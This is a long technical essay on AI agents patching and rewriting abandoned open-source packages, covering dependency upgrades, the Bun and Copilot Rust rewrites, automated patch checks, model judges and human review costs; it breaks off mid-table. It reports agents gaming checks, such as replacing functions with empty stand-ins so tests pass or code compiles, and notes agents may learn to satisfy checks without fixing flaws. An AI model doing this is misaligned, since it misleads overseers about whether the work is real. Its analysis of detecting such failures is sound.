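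Neither npm nor PyPI checks that a release follows the convention, and developers can't always follow it. Python's limit on very long numbers was a breaking change, but it came in releases that raised only the last part of the version number, because users needed the security fix without a larger upgrade.

Upgrades become harder when several packages share a dependency. Suppose a Python program uses packages A and B, and both use package C. A is abandoned and accepts only version 2 of C. The developers of C fixed a flaw in version 3.1, and the current release of B needs version 3. A Python installation normally holds one version of each package, and no version of C works with both A and the current B. In a JavaScript program, npm can install both versions of C, which avoids the conflict but leaves A running on the vulnerable version.

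An agent could backport the fix to version 2 of C, which would change little code but keep B at an older release. Somebody would then have to backport every later fix too. The agent could instead adapt A to version 3, which is more work now but lasts until C's next breaking change. Adapting A is usually better if the program will stay in use for years, and backporting is usually better if attackers are already using the flaw.

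Bots such as GitHub's Dependabot have proposed upgrades for years, and many teams merge them if the program builds and passes its tests. A build can check that a function still exists and still returns a number, but not that it returns the same number. In Python and JavaScript a build checks even less, because a call to a missing function usually fails only when the program reaches that line.

*1 in 5 AI-Generated Security Patches That Pass Tests Still Break Production*, an article about the SCA RemBench benchmark, gives examples from three AI coding tools working on 25 repositories. In Express, a toolkit for web servers, one patch replaced some utility functions with empty stand-ins. The tests passed because none covered those functions, but the server no longer read the parameters in web addresses correctly. In quic-go, a networking library, a patch compared errors with a value from the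 wrong package. It compiled, but the program could no longer recognise certain network errors.

The benchmark score is a weighted mix of compatibility, correctness and precision, so a tool could get 82 out of 100 by losing a few points on every patch without breaking any program. A score of 82 therefore doesn't support the article's claim that about one patch in five introduces a defect. The benchmark's examples are convincing evidence that these failures happen, but the score doesn't measure how often.

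Its most useful result is that the score rose by 7.4 points, to 89.5, when the tool first had to plan by working out what had changed between the two versions of the library and which parts of the program used the library. An agent can check an upgrade against the dependency's release notes and the program's tests and previous behaviour, and with a plan like this it knows which differences to expect.

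Even if the agent does its work well, upgrading quickly is risky because the new version may be malicious. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* reports that half of organisations use third-party libraries within a day of release, and links this to recent attacks in which criminals published malicious versions of popular packages. An agent that installs every release immediately would make the problem worse. Routine upgrades can wait a week, which gives other people time to discover such attacks. If an upgrade fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, it can't wait, so somebody should compare the new code with the old before installing it.

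### Two large rewrites

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript code, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and they kept finding crashes and leaks caused by memory management mistakes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used.

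He chose a close translation over a redesign, so that the new code would match the old almost line by line. The agents first wrote a guide to translating common patterns, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation and at least two others looked for mistakes. These reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

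When Sumner asked the agents to make the code compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, the same shortcut as in the Express patch. He then instructed the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

The agents could check the result against 60,624 existing tests on Linux, or about one for every nine lines of Zig. The tests are in TypeScript, so they ran unchanged on both versions. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on every platform, and he confirmed that the tests were running.

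Nineteen known faults got through anyway. According to Bun's account, most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. In one case the old code updated a list inside a check that ran in every build. The Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler removes from released builds, along with the update inside it. Developers who tested the unreleased build saw nothing wrong. In another case an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the old code used 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed.

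The team has fixed all nineteen faults, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. Nineteen is very low for a change of this size, though it includes only the faults that people had noticed and reported by July. Many people had used the code by then, because Anthropic built it into its coding tool Claude Code in June. Willison confirmed this by finding the unreleased version number in his own installation.

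GitHub took a more gradual approach with Copilot, its coding assistant. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that engineers moved the software that runs Copilot's agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Stephen Toub of Microsoft did most of the work with support from a team, and estimates that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

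The engineers replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases during the rewrite, so a fault in any release could come from only a small part of the new code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, checked by automated tests and human reviewers. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines of Rust each, far more than a person can read closely, so the engineers must have relied heavily on the tests.

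| | Bun | Copilot | Typical abandoned package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 60,624 on Linux, usable on both versions | Automated tests | Often few |
| People who know the code | Its creator and his team | A lead engineer and a team | None |
| Route to users | Preview builds and Claude Code before the general release | 135 releases during the work | One release, if anybody can publish it |
| Who fixes new faults | The same team | The same team | Nobody |

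Rewriting an abandoned package doesn't cost much. Bun's translation cost about $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. At that rate, a 3,000-line library would cost about $900. But the library would also need more than 300 tests to match Bun's test density. An agent can write those tests by observing the old program, but observation alone won't show which of the old results are mistakes.

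### Is a memory-safe rewrite worth it?

The main argument for rewriting abandoned code in a memory-safe language such as Rust is that this protects against memory errors nobody has found yet, whereas a patch fixes only a known flaw. That matters most for code like cJSON, which probably still has undiscovered memory errors.

Bun's rewrite benefited from this protection. The agents copied an old mistake that let the program go one place past the end of a list, and the lower limit on file names made the mistake possible to trigger. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have overwritten whatever came next in memory, which an attacker might be able to exploit. The Rust version stopped with an error instead. A crash can still take down a service, but it is much less dangerous than corrupted memory.

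The protection is incomplete because about 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the compiler can't enforce all of its rules, and Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries. A translated C library would have the same weakness wherever other C programs call it. Copilot's rewrite isn't evidence about memory safety, since TypeScript was already memory-safe and GitHub rewrote Copilot for speed and so that other programs could embed it.

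The main argument against rewriting is that old code contains knowledge that nobody documented. Babushka (2026), in *Most rewrites serve the engineer, not the business*, describes working code as a record of bugs that people found and fixed. An odd condition or delay may have been added after a failure years ago, and a rewrite that leaves it out will bring that failure back.

This is a strong objection to redesigning a program but a weaker one to translating it closely. Bun's agents kept the odd conditions because they copied the code's structure, and most of the faults came from differences between the languages. A close translation also keeps the old mistakes and needs more `unsafe` code. Those drawbacks are usually worth accepting for abandoned software, because nobody is left to explain which oddities matter.

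*Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that could help with research programs whose developers have moved on. The add-on runs the old and new versions on identical inputs, a form of differential testing, and gives each behaviour a verdict such as "PROVEN". That label is too strong, because matching results on a sample of inputs can't rule out a difference on other inputs.

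A rewrite also creates maintenance work. Fixes that Debian or a fork publishes for the C version will no longer apply, so somebody has to translate each one. Some users may be unable to switch. When Python's widely used `cryptography` package began to require Rust in 2021, people on less common processors could no longer build it.

A close translation therefore makes the most sense for a small library that reads untrusted data in a well-documented format, has a history of memory errors and has a team ready to maintain the new version. Without that team, a backport or a narrow patch is better, because other people's fixes will still apply to the program.

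## Checking thousands of patches by machine

Agents can write patches faster than people can read them, so automatic checks have to reject most of the bad ones first. These checks are good at finding patches that still let a program crash, but much worse at finding patches that make it produce wrong results. The usual way to check a result is to compare it with the output of a trusted version of the program, but abandoned software often has no such version.

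The table lists nine checks in a sensible order. Most of those that need few resources come first, so that the more demanding ones run only on patches that have passed the earlier checks.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the old version | Missing tools or source code | Everything about the patch itself |
| Run the PoC on both versions | Patches that don't stop the known attack | Other routes to the same flaw |
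| Generate related attacks | Patches that stop only the known attack | Wrong results, and attacks the tool doesn't find |
| Run the existing tests | Damage to features that somebody tested | Damage to everything else |
| Record current behaviour as new tests | Changes on the recorded inputs | Mistakes that were already there |
| Compare old and new versions on benign inputs | Changes that nobody thought to test | Whether a change is right |
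| Run dependents' tests | Damage to other public programs | Damage to private programs |
| Prove that the program can't crash | Every crash within stated limits | Wrong results |
| Ask a separate model to judge the patch | Deleted features and misplaced fixes | Mistakes the judge shares with the patch's author |

### Reproducing the flaw

Every later comparison depends on having a working copy of the old version. The agent should build the old and patched versions with the same compiler and settings, because these can determine whether a flaw shows up. Rogers found that a few of his cJSON attacks crashed the program only in an unoptimised build with two sanitizers enabled together. In one attack, the program ran out of memory for nested calls after 5,333 levels. Without the sanitizers, it would have had room for 87,155 levels, so the library's own limit of 10,000 stopped the attack first.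 An agent that confirmed this attack in the build with sanitizers and tested its patch in the build without them could wrongly conclude that the patch had fixed the flaw.

Some flaws also appear only in some runs, so Le and colleagues ran each PoC ten times and rejected the patch if any run crashed. If a flaw causes a crash in one run out of five, an unrepaired program would survive a single run 80% of the time, but ten in a row only 11% of the time. Their test also ignored errors that the program raised on purpose, since refusing a malicious input can be the right response.

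Many evaluations check only that a patch stops the PoC and passes the project's existing functional tests. By that standard, Claude Code repaired 16 of 19 Java flaws in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

These two checks miss most faulty patches. In the experiment by Le and colleagues, 75% of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that failed the maintainers' own tests passed the PoC check, and about 86% passed the older tests.

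A passing test can also check less than it appears to. One of cJSON's tests is meant to confirm that applying edits to a missing document doesn't crash the program. Rogers found that the test passes only because its edits are not in a list, so the function returns before reaching the faulty line.

### Generating related attacks

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and checks for crashes. *PatchBench* ran two kinds for ten minutes each on every flaw. One started from the PoC, followed the same route through the program, then branched off at a decision point, and it found a median of 33 new attacks per flaw. The other explored the program more widely from a small set of ordinary inputs and found a median of four.

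Fuzzing near the known attack is therefore the better use of limited time, and it is quick enough to use on every flaw. At twenty minutes each, 1,000 flaws take about 333 hours of machine time, or a little over three hours on 100 machines.

Fuzzers usually detect only crashes and memory errors, and many flaws cause neither. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that breaks a program's implicit rules, and explains that automated tools rarely detect them. For example, if a program requests item 18,446,744,073,709,551,617 from a list of three, cJSON returns the second item. The number is too large for the counter and wraps round to 1, which is the second item because cJSON counts from 0. The C language permits this wrapping, so sanitizers don't report it.

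### How *PatchBench* checks results

*PatchBench* has one of the most thorough published methods for checking whether a patch preserves a program's normal behaviour. It relies on a correctly repaired version of each program, which the researchers prepared by hand from the developers' fix. They discarded tasks in which the official fix had not dealt with the root cause, and removed unrelated changes from many of the others. They then checked each agent's patch as follows:

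1. They sorted the fuzzers' inputs. An input that crashed the old program but not the repaired one counted as an attack, and one that crashed neither counted as benign.
2. They ran the patched program on the attacks. It could refuse an input or process it, but it could not cause a memory error.
3. They ran it on the benign inputs. It could not cause a memory error here either, and its output had to match the repaired version's.
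4. They ran the project's tests, counting only those that the repaired version passed.

Two details of the output comparison are worth copying. The researchers compared only final results, because two correct programs can reach the same answer through different intermediate steps. They also ran the repaired version three times on each input and dropped any input whose result varied, which prevents false alarms caused by randomness in the program.

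Across the eleven agents, about 15% of the patches that passed every other check failed this comparison.

Someone fixing an unfixed flaw in an abandoned package can't use this method in full, because nobody has made a correct version yet. This affects how inputs are sorted as well as how outputs are compared. If an input crashes both the old and the patched program, the patch may be incomplete or the input may have triggered a different flaw. cJSON has thirteen memory and overload flaws on Rogers's list alone, so such crashes would probably be common. Comparing the crash reports helps, but a single flaw can cause several different crashes.

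*PatchBench* suggests comparing the patched program with the old one. This finds both intended and unintended differences, so the right ones have to be identified using another source, such as a published standard, the documentation, a fix from a fork or Linux distribution, or another library that does the same job.

### Recording what the program does now

Before changing anything, the agent can run the old version on many benign inputs and save the results as tests. This gives a package with few tests many more, which can check later patches even if the old version no longer builds.

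These tests record the program's mistakes along with its features. Rogers describes a cJSON function that compares two documents and damages them if their keys are not in alphabetical order. If a program then adds a new key to one of them, cJSON reports success but the key is missing. An agent testing this would save the output without the key as the expected result, and a later patch that corrected the mistake would fail the test. The agent should label such tests as observed behaviour, so that whoever sees a failure knows to check whether the old or the new result is right.

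Differential testing also compares the two versions on new inputs. If a patch changes the result for one document in 10,000, a comparison on 10,000 random documents has a 63% chance of including an affected one, and a comparison on 30,000 has a 95% chance. A computer can process that many small documents quickly.

These chances apply only if the test documents resemble the ones people use. A fuzzer's inputs are often strange or nearly empty, so the agent should add examples from the documentation, existing tests and other programs that use the package. A company patching its own copy can also test with its own data.

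### A correct fix that fails the comparison

One of the cJSON flaws shows why an agent can't simply reject every patch that changes a program's output. In JSON Patch, each edit uses a path to identify the part of the document to change. The path `/a/b` means the key `b` inside `a`. Within a key, `~1` stands for a slash and `~0` for a tilde, so `/a~1b` means a single key called `a/b`.

When cJSON edits a document, it decodes these paths incorrectly. It puts the slash one place too far along, and it doesn't move the remaining characters back to fill the gap. Rogers warns that it is easy to notice the misplaced slash and overlook the missing characters. The table compares the faulty version, a partial fix that corrects only the position of the slash, and a full fix.

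| Path | Key in the faulty version | Key after the partial fix | Correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/a~1b` | `a~/` | `a/1` | `a/b` |
| `/foo~1bar` | `foo~/ba` | `foo/1ba` | `foo/bar` |
| `/m~0n` | `m~0` | `m~0` | `m~n` |
| `/a~1` | `a~` | `a/` | `a/` |

According to DevGuard's *CVE-2026-29036* (2026), attackers can use the flaw to corrupt data or delete the wrong keys without causing an error, and possibly to bypass access controls. The program doesn't crash, so sanitizers won't detect the flaw.

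Comparing the two versions' output on the path `/a~1b` would flag the correct fix, because the old version creates the key `a~/` and the fixed version creates `a/b`. A test that recorded the old behaviour would also fail. If the agent rejected every patch that changed the output, it would reject the correct fix and accept a patch that did nothing.

RFC 6901, the standard for these paths, defines the two codes and includes `/a~1b` among its examples. Under that standard, the full fix is correct and both the old version and the partial fix are wrong. One example isn't enough, because the partial fix gives the right answer when the code comes at the end, as the last row of the table shows.

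The agent can also predict which results should change. cJSON has separate code for looking up a value, and that code already decodes paths correctly. The fix should therefore affect only edits whose paths have `~0` or `~1` in the last part. Any other difference is probably a mistake. The test inputs have to include such paths. Keys with slashes or tildes are uncommon, so the two versions could agree on a million ordinary documents that never test the fix.

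The agent can also use the correct lookup code to test edits without a repaired version. It adds a value at a path and then looks up the same path, which should return that value. The old version fails this test for `/a~1b`, and so does the partial fix. The agent can repeat the test with thousands of random keys without knowing the right answer for any of them. But the test can't find mistakes that the editing and lookup code share. Both convert oversized list positions in the same wrong way, so an item added at such a position will appear to be in the right place.

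Even with a clear standard, a correct fix can cause trouble for existing users. A document edited with the old version may already contain the wrong key, `a~/`. An instruction to replace the value at `/a~1b` found that key before the fix but will fail afterward. Whoever releases the patch should warn users and explain how to rename the affected keys.

Many programs have no standard that settles such cases. If the documentation and similar programs don't settle them either, a person has to decide. The agent should first group the differences by cause, so that the person can answer one question about tildes instead of 400 separate reports of changed keys.

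### Testing the programs that depend on the package

Other programs' tests can reveal uses of a package that its own developers never considered. The agent finds public programs that depend on the package and runs their tests twice, first with the old version and then with the patched one. The first run is necessary because some tests fail even without the patch. Rust's developers similarly use a tool called Crater to build and test public Rust packages with a new version of the compiler.

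This check can catch only the mistakes that the dependent programs' tests cover. Debian ran it on its cJSON patches, but the one dependent program had no meaningful tests. The registry's list of dependents may also omit programs with a vendored copy, and it always omits private programs. If a dependent's tests fail, the agent still has to find out whether the patch is wrong or the dependent relied on the old mistake.

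### What a formal proof covers

A fuzzer checks only the inputs it tries, while a formal proof can cover every input up to a stated limit. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, so they were impractical for most software.

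EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds data into a library. The proofs guarantee that the program will finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for inputs under 64 MB on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into precise mathematical statements and then proved them. The proofs total about 180 million lines written for Rocq, a program that checks proofs. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug was a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML.

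Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for this approach as weak because it comes from one vendor's report. That is a reason to be cautious about how well the approach will work on other software, but not to doubt the proofs, which a computer can check.

A more serious limit is that a program can avoid crashing and still be useless. A patch that made cJSON refuse every document could pass a no-crash proof, and so could a version that still had the key-escaping flaw. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note that, in general, a proof establishes only what is in its specification, and only about the model it uses. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company, Runtime Verification, works on formal methods, argue that AI has made proofs easy enough to produce that writing the right specification is now the main difficulty.

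A published standard can supply part of that specification. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows its standard, RFC 1950. Proving that cJSON's short decoding function follows RFC 6901 should be much easier and would rule out the key-escaping flaw.

A proof can also miss problems outside the part it covers. Most people run cJSON on processors other than RISC-V, and their programs may call functions that the proved entry points never reach. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which formally verified systems failed mostly where they connected to unverified code. Many abandoned packages have no fuzzing tests to start from, so an agent would have to write the entry points first.

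### Asking another model to judge

A language model can read a patch and notice problems that are hard to write a test for, such as a deleted feature or a fix in the wrong place. The best figure for how well this works comes from a benchmark of real CVE fixes that Lbath and colleagues cite, in which a model's verdicts agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases.

That figure doesn't show how many bad patches the judge would accept. Suppose it judges 1,000 patches, half of them good, and gets 150 wrong. If those 150 are all good patches that it rejected, it accepts no bad ones. If they are all bad patches that it accepted, 23% of the 650 patches it accepts are bad. Anyone choosing a judge should therefore ask for its error rates on good and bad patches separately.

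Agreement can also look high just because most of the patches are good. If 90% are good, a judge that accepts everything will agree with careful readers 90% of the time.

Judges can do much worse on difficult flaws. In 1Password's study, agreement was only 65.9%, and the models mostly missed the bug in the official Linux fix because they treated that fix as correct. A judge given a borrowed fix as a reference may therefore miss mistakes in it.

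A judge is probably more useful if it works from the results of the other checks. Given a list of changed outputs, it can look for the lines of code responsible and check whether the documentation supports each change. It should work without the first agent's explanation, which might lead it to accept a mistake. Its instructions may not need to be elaborate, since Anthropic found that the simplest of four ways of using models to find logic bugs worked best.

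### How many bad patches get through

The share of accepted patches that are bad depends on how many were bad to begin with. Suppose a check accepts 95% of good patches and 20% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 patches, half of them good, it accepts 475 good patches and 100 bad ones, so 17% of the 575 accepted patches are bad.

A second check with the same error rates would accept about 451 of the 475 good patches. If the two checks are independent, meaning that a bad patch that passed the first is no more likely than any other bad patch to pass the second, it would also accept 20 of the 100 bad ones. The share of bad patches among those that passed both checks would then fall to about 4%.

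The table repeats the calculation for agents of different quality. The first row uses the 26% success rate from 1Password's study.

| Good patches out of 1,000 | Good accepted by one check | Bad accepted by one check | Bad share after one check | Bad share after two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 247 | 148 | 37% | 11% |
| 500 | 475 | 100 | 17% | 4% |
| 900 | 855 | 20 | 2% | 0.5% |

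A better agent therefore helps as much as a better check. For the same reason, a check that has worked well on simple flaws can let through many more bad patches when the same agent works on complex ones.

The second check may not help at all if it misses the same errors as the first. For example, two tools that look only for crashes would both accept a patch that gives wrong results, and two judges based on the same model may misread the same line. If the second check accepts all 100 of the bad patches that got past the first and still rejects 5% of the good ones, the share of bad patches among those accepted rises slightly, to 18%.

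Different language models can also make the same mistakes. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three versions of a program, all written by language models, achieved only 43% of the reliability gain that independent versions would have given. That study was about writing programs, so it is only a rough guide to judging patches. If the same fraction applied here, the second check would remove 34 bad patches instead of 80, and about 13% of the accepted patches would be bad.

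The best second check is one that works differently from the first. Fuzzing, comparing outputs and testing against a published standard are likely to give wrong results on different patches. Adding a third judge is likely to help less than adding a different kind of check.

Each extra check also rejects some good patches. In the example, two checks reject about 49 of the 500 good ones, and the flaws those patches would have fixed stay open until an agent tries again. When a good patch fails, the agent should receive the reason. But if it keeps revising until every check passes, it may learn to satisfy the checks without fixing the flaw, so whoever runs the process should hide at least one check from it.

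All of these calculations need measured error rates, which few tools have. Lbath and colleagues list developing checks with known error rates as one of the field's open problems. To measure a check's error rates, its developers have to run it on patches that people have already confirmed as good or bad. The bad ones should include patches that stop the PoC and pass the existing tests, because testing only on obviously broken patches would make the check look more accurate than it is.

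### Auditing a sample

Human auditors can estimate how many bad patches get through by closely examining a random sample of the accepted ones. If 1% of accepted patches were bad, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if auditors examine 300 patches and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of accepted patches are bad.

After a clean audit, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of patches examined. With 100 clean patches the limit is 3%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000. If the auditors find one bad patch among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

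In the earlier example with two independent checks, about 4% of accepted patches were bad. Auditors would expect to find around 13 bad patches in a sample of 300, so finding none would be good evidence that the real checks work better than the ones in the example. But a 1% failure rate can still do a lot of damage. If an agent's patches for 10,000 packages pass the checks, up to 100 packages could receive a bad one.

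The limit also holds only if the auditors notice every bad patch. If they miss 30% of them, finding none in a sample of 300 supports a limit of about 1.4%. They will miss more if they only repeat the automatic checks, so they should read the code and look for other ways to trigger the flaw.

The result applies only to patches like the ones in the sample. If only 30 of the 300 patches fixed complex flaws, the limit for such patches is about 10%, so the auditors should sample them separately. They should also take a new sample whenever the agent's model or the checks change.

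## Human review when there are more patches than reviewers

Team Atlanta found that people who read patches closely catch mistakes that automatic checks miss, but there are too few reviewers to read every patch this way. At two hours each, 1,000 patches would keep one reviewer busy for about a year. Whoever runs a repair programme therefore has to decide which patches people should review closely.

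### Most reported flaws stay open

Lbath and colleagues counted how many reports led to a fix in several programmes that look for flaws in other people's software.

| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's bug-finding agent | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after a security firm's review | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
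| syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel automatically | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |

The syzbot row covers fixes made within 90 days of reports from 2019 to 2023, before language models did this work. The other rows are totals up to October or November 2026.

The programmes differ in their targets and in how valid, severe and old their findings are, so Lbath and colleagues warn against concluding that maintainers fix reports that arrive in small numbers or that an expert has checked, and ignore the rest. According to Anthropic (2026), the reviewed reports give priority to serious flaws, while the direct ones may include false alarms. Both differences would widen the gap between 25% and 5%, whatever effect the review itself had.

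The totals also include recent reports that maintainers have had little time to fix. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* shows that Patch the Planet's total includes reports that people closed while sorting them, so nobody will fix those. More than a hundred of the reports on that page concern one project, scapy, a tool for handling network packets. Results also vary between projects within a programme. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* lists fixes for all three flaws it reported in Apache Avro, a data-format library, and for none of the five in BlueZ, Linux's Bluetooth software.

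By 2 November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports but had patched only 629 of the flaws, so most of the unpatched reports had already received a response. In Patch the Planet, 1,376 of 2,055 reports had no patch yet, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. Maintainers had merged 472 of the other 679 patches, and 207 were still open. Agents could write many of the missing patches, but someone would then have to review them.

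### How the programmes divide the work

Project Glasswing avoids part of the problem by having organisations search their own code. Anthropic started it in April 2026 by giving about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. TNW (2026) reports that patching couldn't keep pace with discovery.

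Anthropic relies on six outside security firms to check the possible flaws its models find in open-source code. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. At their average pace over the past year, they would need about five more years to review the rest.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a process that starts with a conversation between the maintainer and an engineer from Trail of Bits, who then spends a week on the project. Models search the code, build testing tools and look for variants of old flaws, and separate agents discard duplicates and likely false alarms. Before the maintainer sees a finding, engineers check it by hand, which includes reproducing it, comparing it with the project's documentation and correcting its severity. The engineers also prepare patches, and the maintainer decides which to use. These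 checks don't guarantee good patches, and 1Password's researchers criticised two of them.

**MDASH**, a pilot by GitHub and its owner Microsoft, filters findings much more heavily. It reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed the remaining flaws and worked out a fix for each.

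The manual checks took about two days per project. That is about one hour of work per report sent if the two days are one person's time, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked both days. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached a release.

### What maintainers complain about

In 2025 maintainers complained mostly about worthless reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of that year's security reports were legitimate, and he stopped paying rewards for reports. Lbath and colleagues note that by October 2026 he was describing a high volume of good reports. Metabase (2026), which makes data-analysis software, used to receive about 10 security reports a month, most of them trivial or wrong. Since January 2026 it has received about 10 a week, many of them valid.

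Better reports can mean more work for maintainers, who have to fix real flaws as well as read about them. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says that some projects now get hundreds of reports at once, and that each may take two to eight hours of unbudgeted time. At that rate, 100 reports would take 5 to 20 weeks of full-time work. Many of the people who submit these reports can't answer follow-up questions.

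Some of this work is avoidable. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) reports that the company lowered its count of reported flaws in November after discovering that many duplicated its own earlier findings. Trail of Bits found that models tend to rate every flaw as critical unless someone gives them the project's own criteria.

More seriously, one maintainer in Patch the Planet says other AI-generated reports usually identify a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model of our project", meaning what the software is supposed to withstand. For example, a report might assume an attacker could edit a settings file when only the server's owner can. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, but an outside human could make the same mistake.

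### What changes without a maintainer

An abandoned project has no maintainer to overwhelm with patches. A repair programme can hire reviewers, and can hire more if the queue of patches grows, but these reviewers didn't write the code and don't know why it works as it does.

| Task | Patch the Planet | MDASH | Abandoned package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Models directed by engineers | A model | An agent |
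| Reject false alarms | Agents, then engineers | GitHub's team, then Microsoft's researchers | An agent, then an outside reviewer |
| Explain what the code should do | Maintainer | Maintainer | Nobody |
| Accept the patch | Maintainer | Maintainer | Whoever publishes it |
| Deal with later problems | Maintainer | Maintainer | Nobody, unless someone agrees to |

Trail of Bits' *Celebrating our 2025 open-source contributions* (2026) acknowledges that the company's engineers can submit a fix and move on, while maintainers are still keeping everything working a year later. A reviewer who approves a patch to an abandoned package may be the only person who has understood that part of the code in years, and that knowledge is lost if the reviewer moves on too.

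Reviewers can reduce the loss by writing down what they learn. Trail of Bits found that the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python encryption projects, greatly reduced false alarms. The reviewer of an abandoned package could write a page listing which inputs come from strangers, what the program promises its users and which odd results seem deliberate. Later agents and reviewers could start from that page, as long as the reviewer marks any guesses.

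### What an outside reviewer can judge

An outside reviewer can judge anything that can be settled from the code and public documents, such as whether the patch fixes the cause, whether an attacker could reach the flaw another way, whether the result follows a published standard, and whether the patch contains unrelated changes. The reviewer can't tell whether a private program depends on undocumented behavior, or whether a strange condition in the code prevents a failure that somebody saw ten years ago.

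Even people who know a project disagree about what to accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) asked four maintainers to judge 296 patches from AI agents. As a check on their consistency, they also judged 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. With so few patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. Maintainers could also ask for changes because of code quality, so a rejection doesn't mean the patch was broken. But a single approval is still a noisy signal, and a second reviewer is worth having when a mistake would affect many users.

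Reviewers may also trust the agent too much. The best evidence comes from other fields. In a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced classified about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. The size of the effect may differ for code review, but a reviewer who is new to an abandoned package, like the inexperienced radiologists, has little knowledge to set against a confident suggestion.

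Reviewers can limit this effect by working in a set order. They should first read the crash report and the old code, and note the likely cause and where a fix belongs. They should look at the agent's patch, its explanation and the results of the automated checks only after that. Whoever manages the queue can also mix in a few patches already known to be bad, to see how many each reviewer misses.

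### Sorting 1,000 patches

Reviewing 1,000 patches at two hours each would take one person 2,000 hours, or 50 weeks of 40 hours. Two hours is optimistic for unfamiliar code. According to 商傳媒, an ImageMagick maintainer in the MDASH pilot says that just reading and understanding a typical security report takes 30 to 60 minutes. At eight hours per patch, the top of Robinson's range, the same review would take four years.

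Review is also the expensive part of a repair. At $100 an hour, a two-hour review costs $200, while an agent can write a patch for a few dollars. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August 2026, but TNW describes the money as credits. If these are credits for using Anthropic's models, they will pay for more patches but not for reviewers. Lbath and colleagues advise funders to spend more on review, patches and backports than on finding more flaws.

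Sorting can cut the hours by about half. Three facts about each patch are useful:

- **Reach:** how many programs use the package, and whether data from strangers gets to the changed code.
- **Size of the change:** how much of the program's behaviour the patch could alter, which matters more than the number of lines.
- **Failed checks:** whether the patch failed a test outright, or changed an output in a way that nobody has explained.

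The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes a similar rule for reports. The foundation ranks them by how people deploy the software rather than by severity label alone.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patches fail a test and go back to the agent. The table compares two ways of reviewing the other 800, assuming that a reviewer catches 50% of bad patches in one hour, 70% in two and 80% in four. These figures and the numbers of bad patches are invented.

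| Group | Patches | Bad | Sorted review | Hours | Bad patches missed | Missed with two hours for every patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide reach, large change or unexplained output | 150 | 30 | Four hours each | 600 | 6 | 9 |
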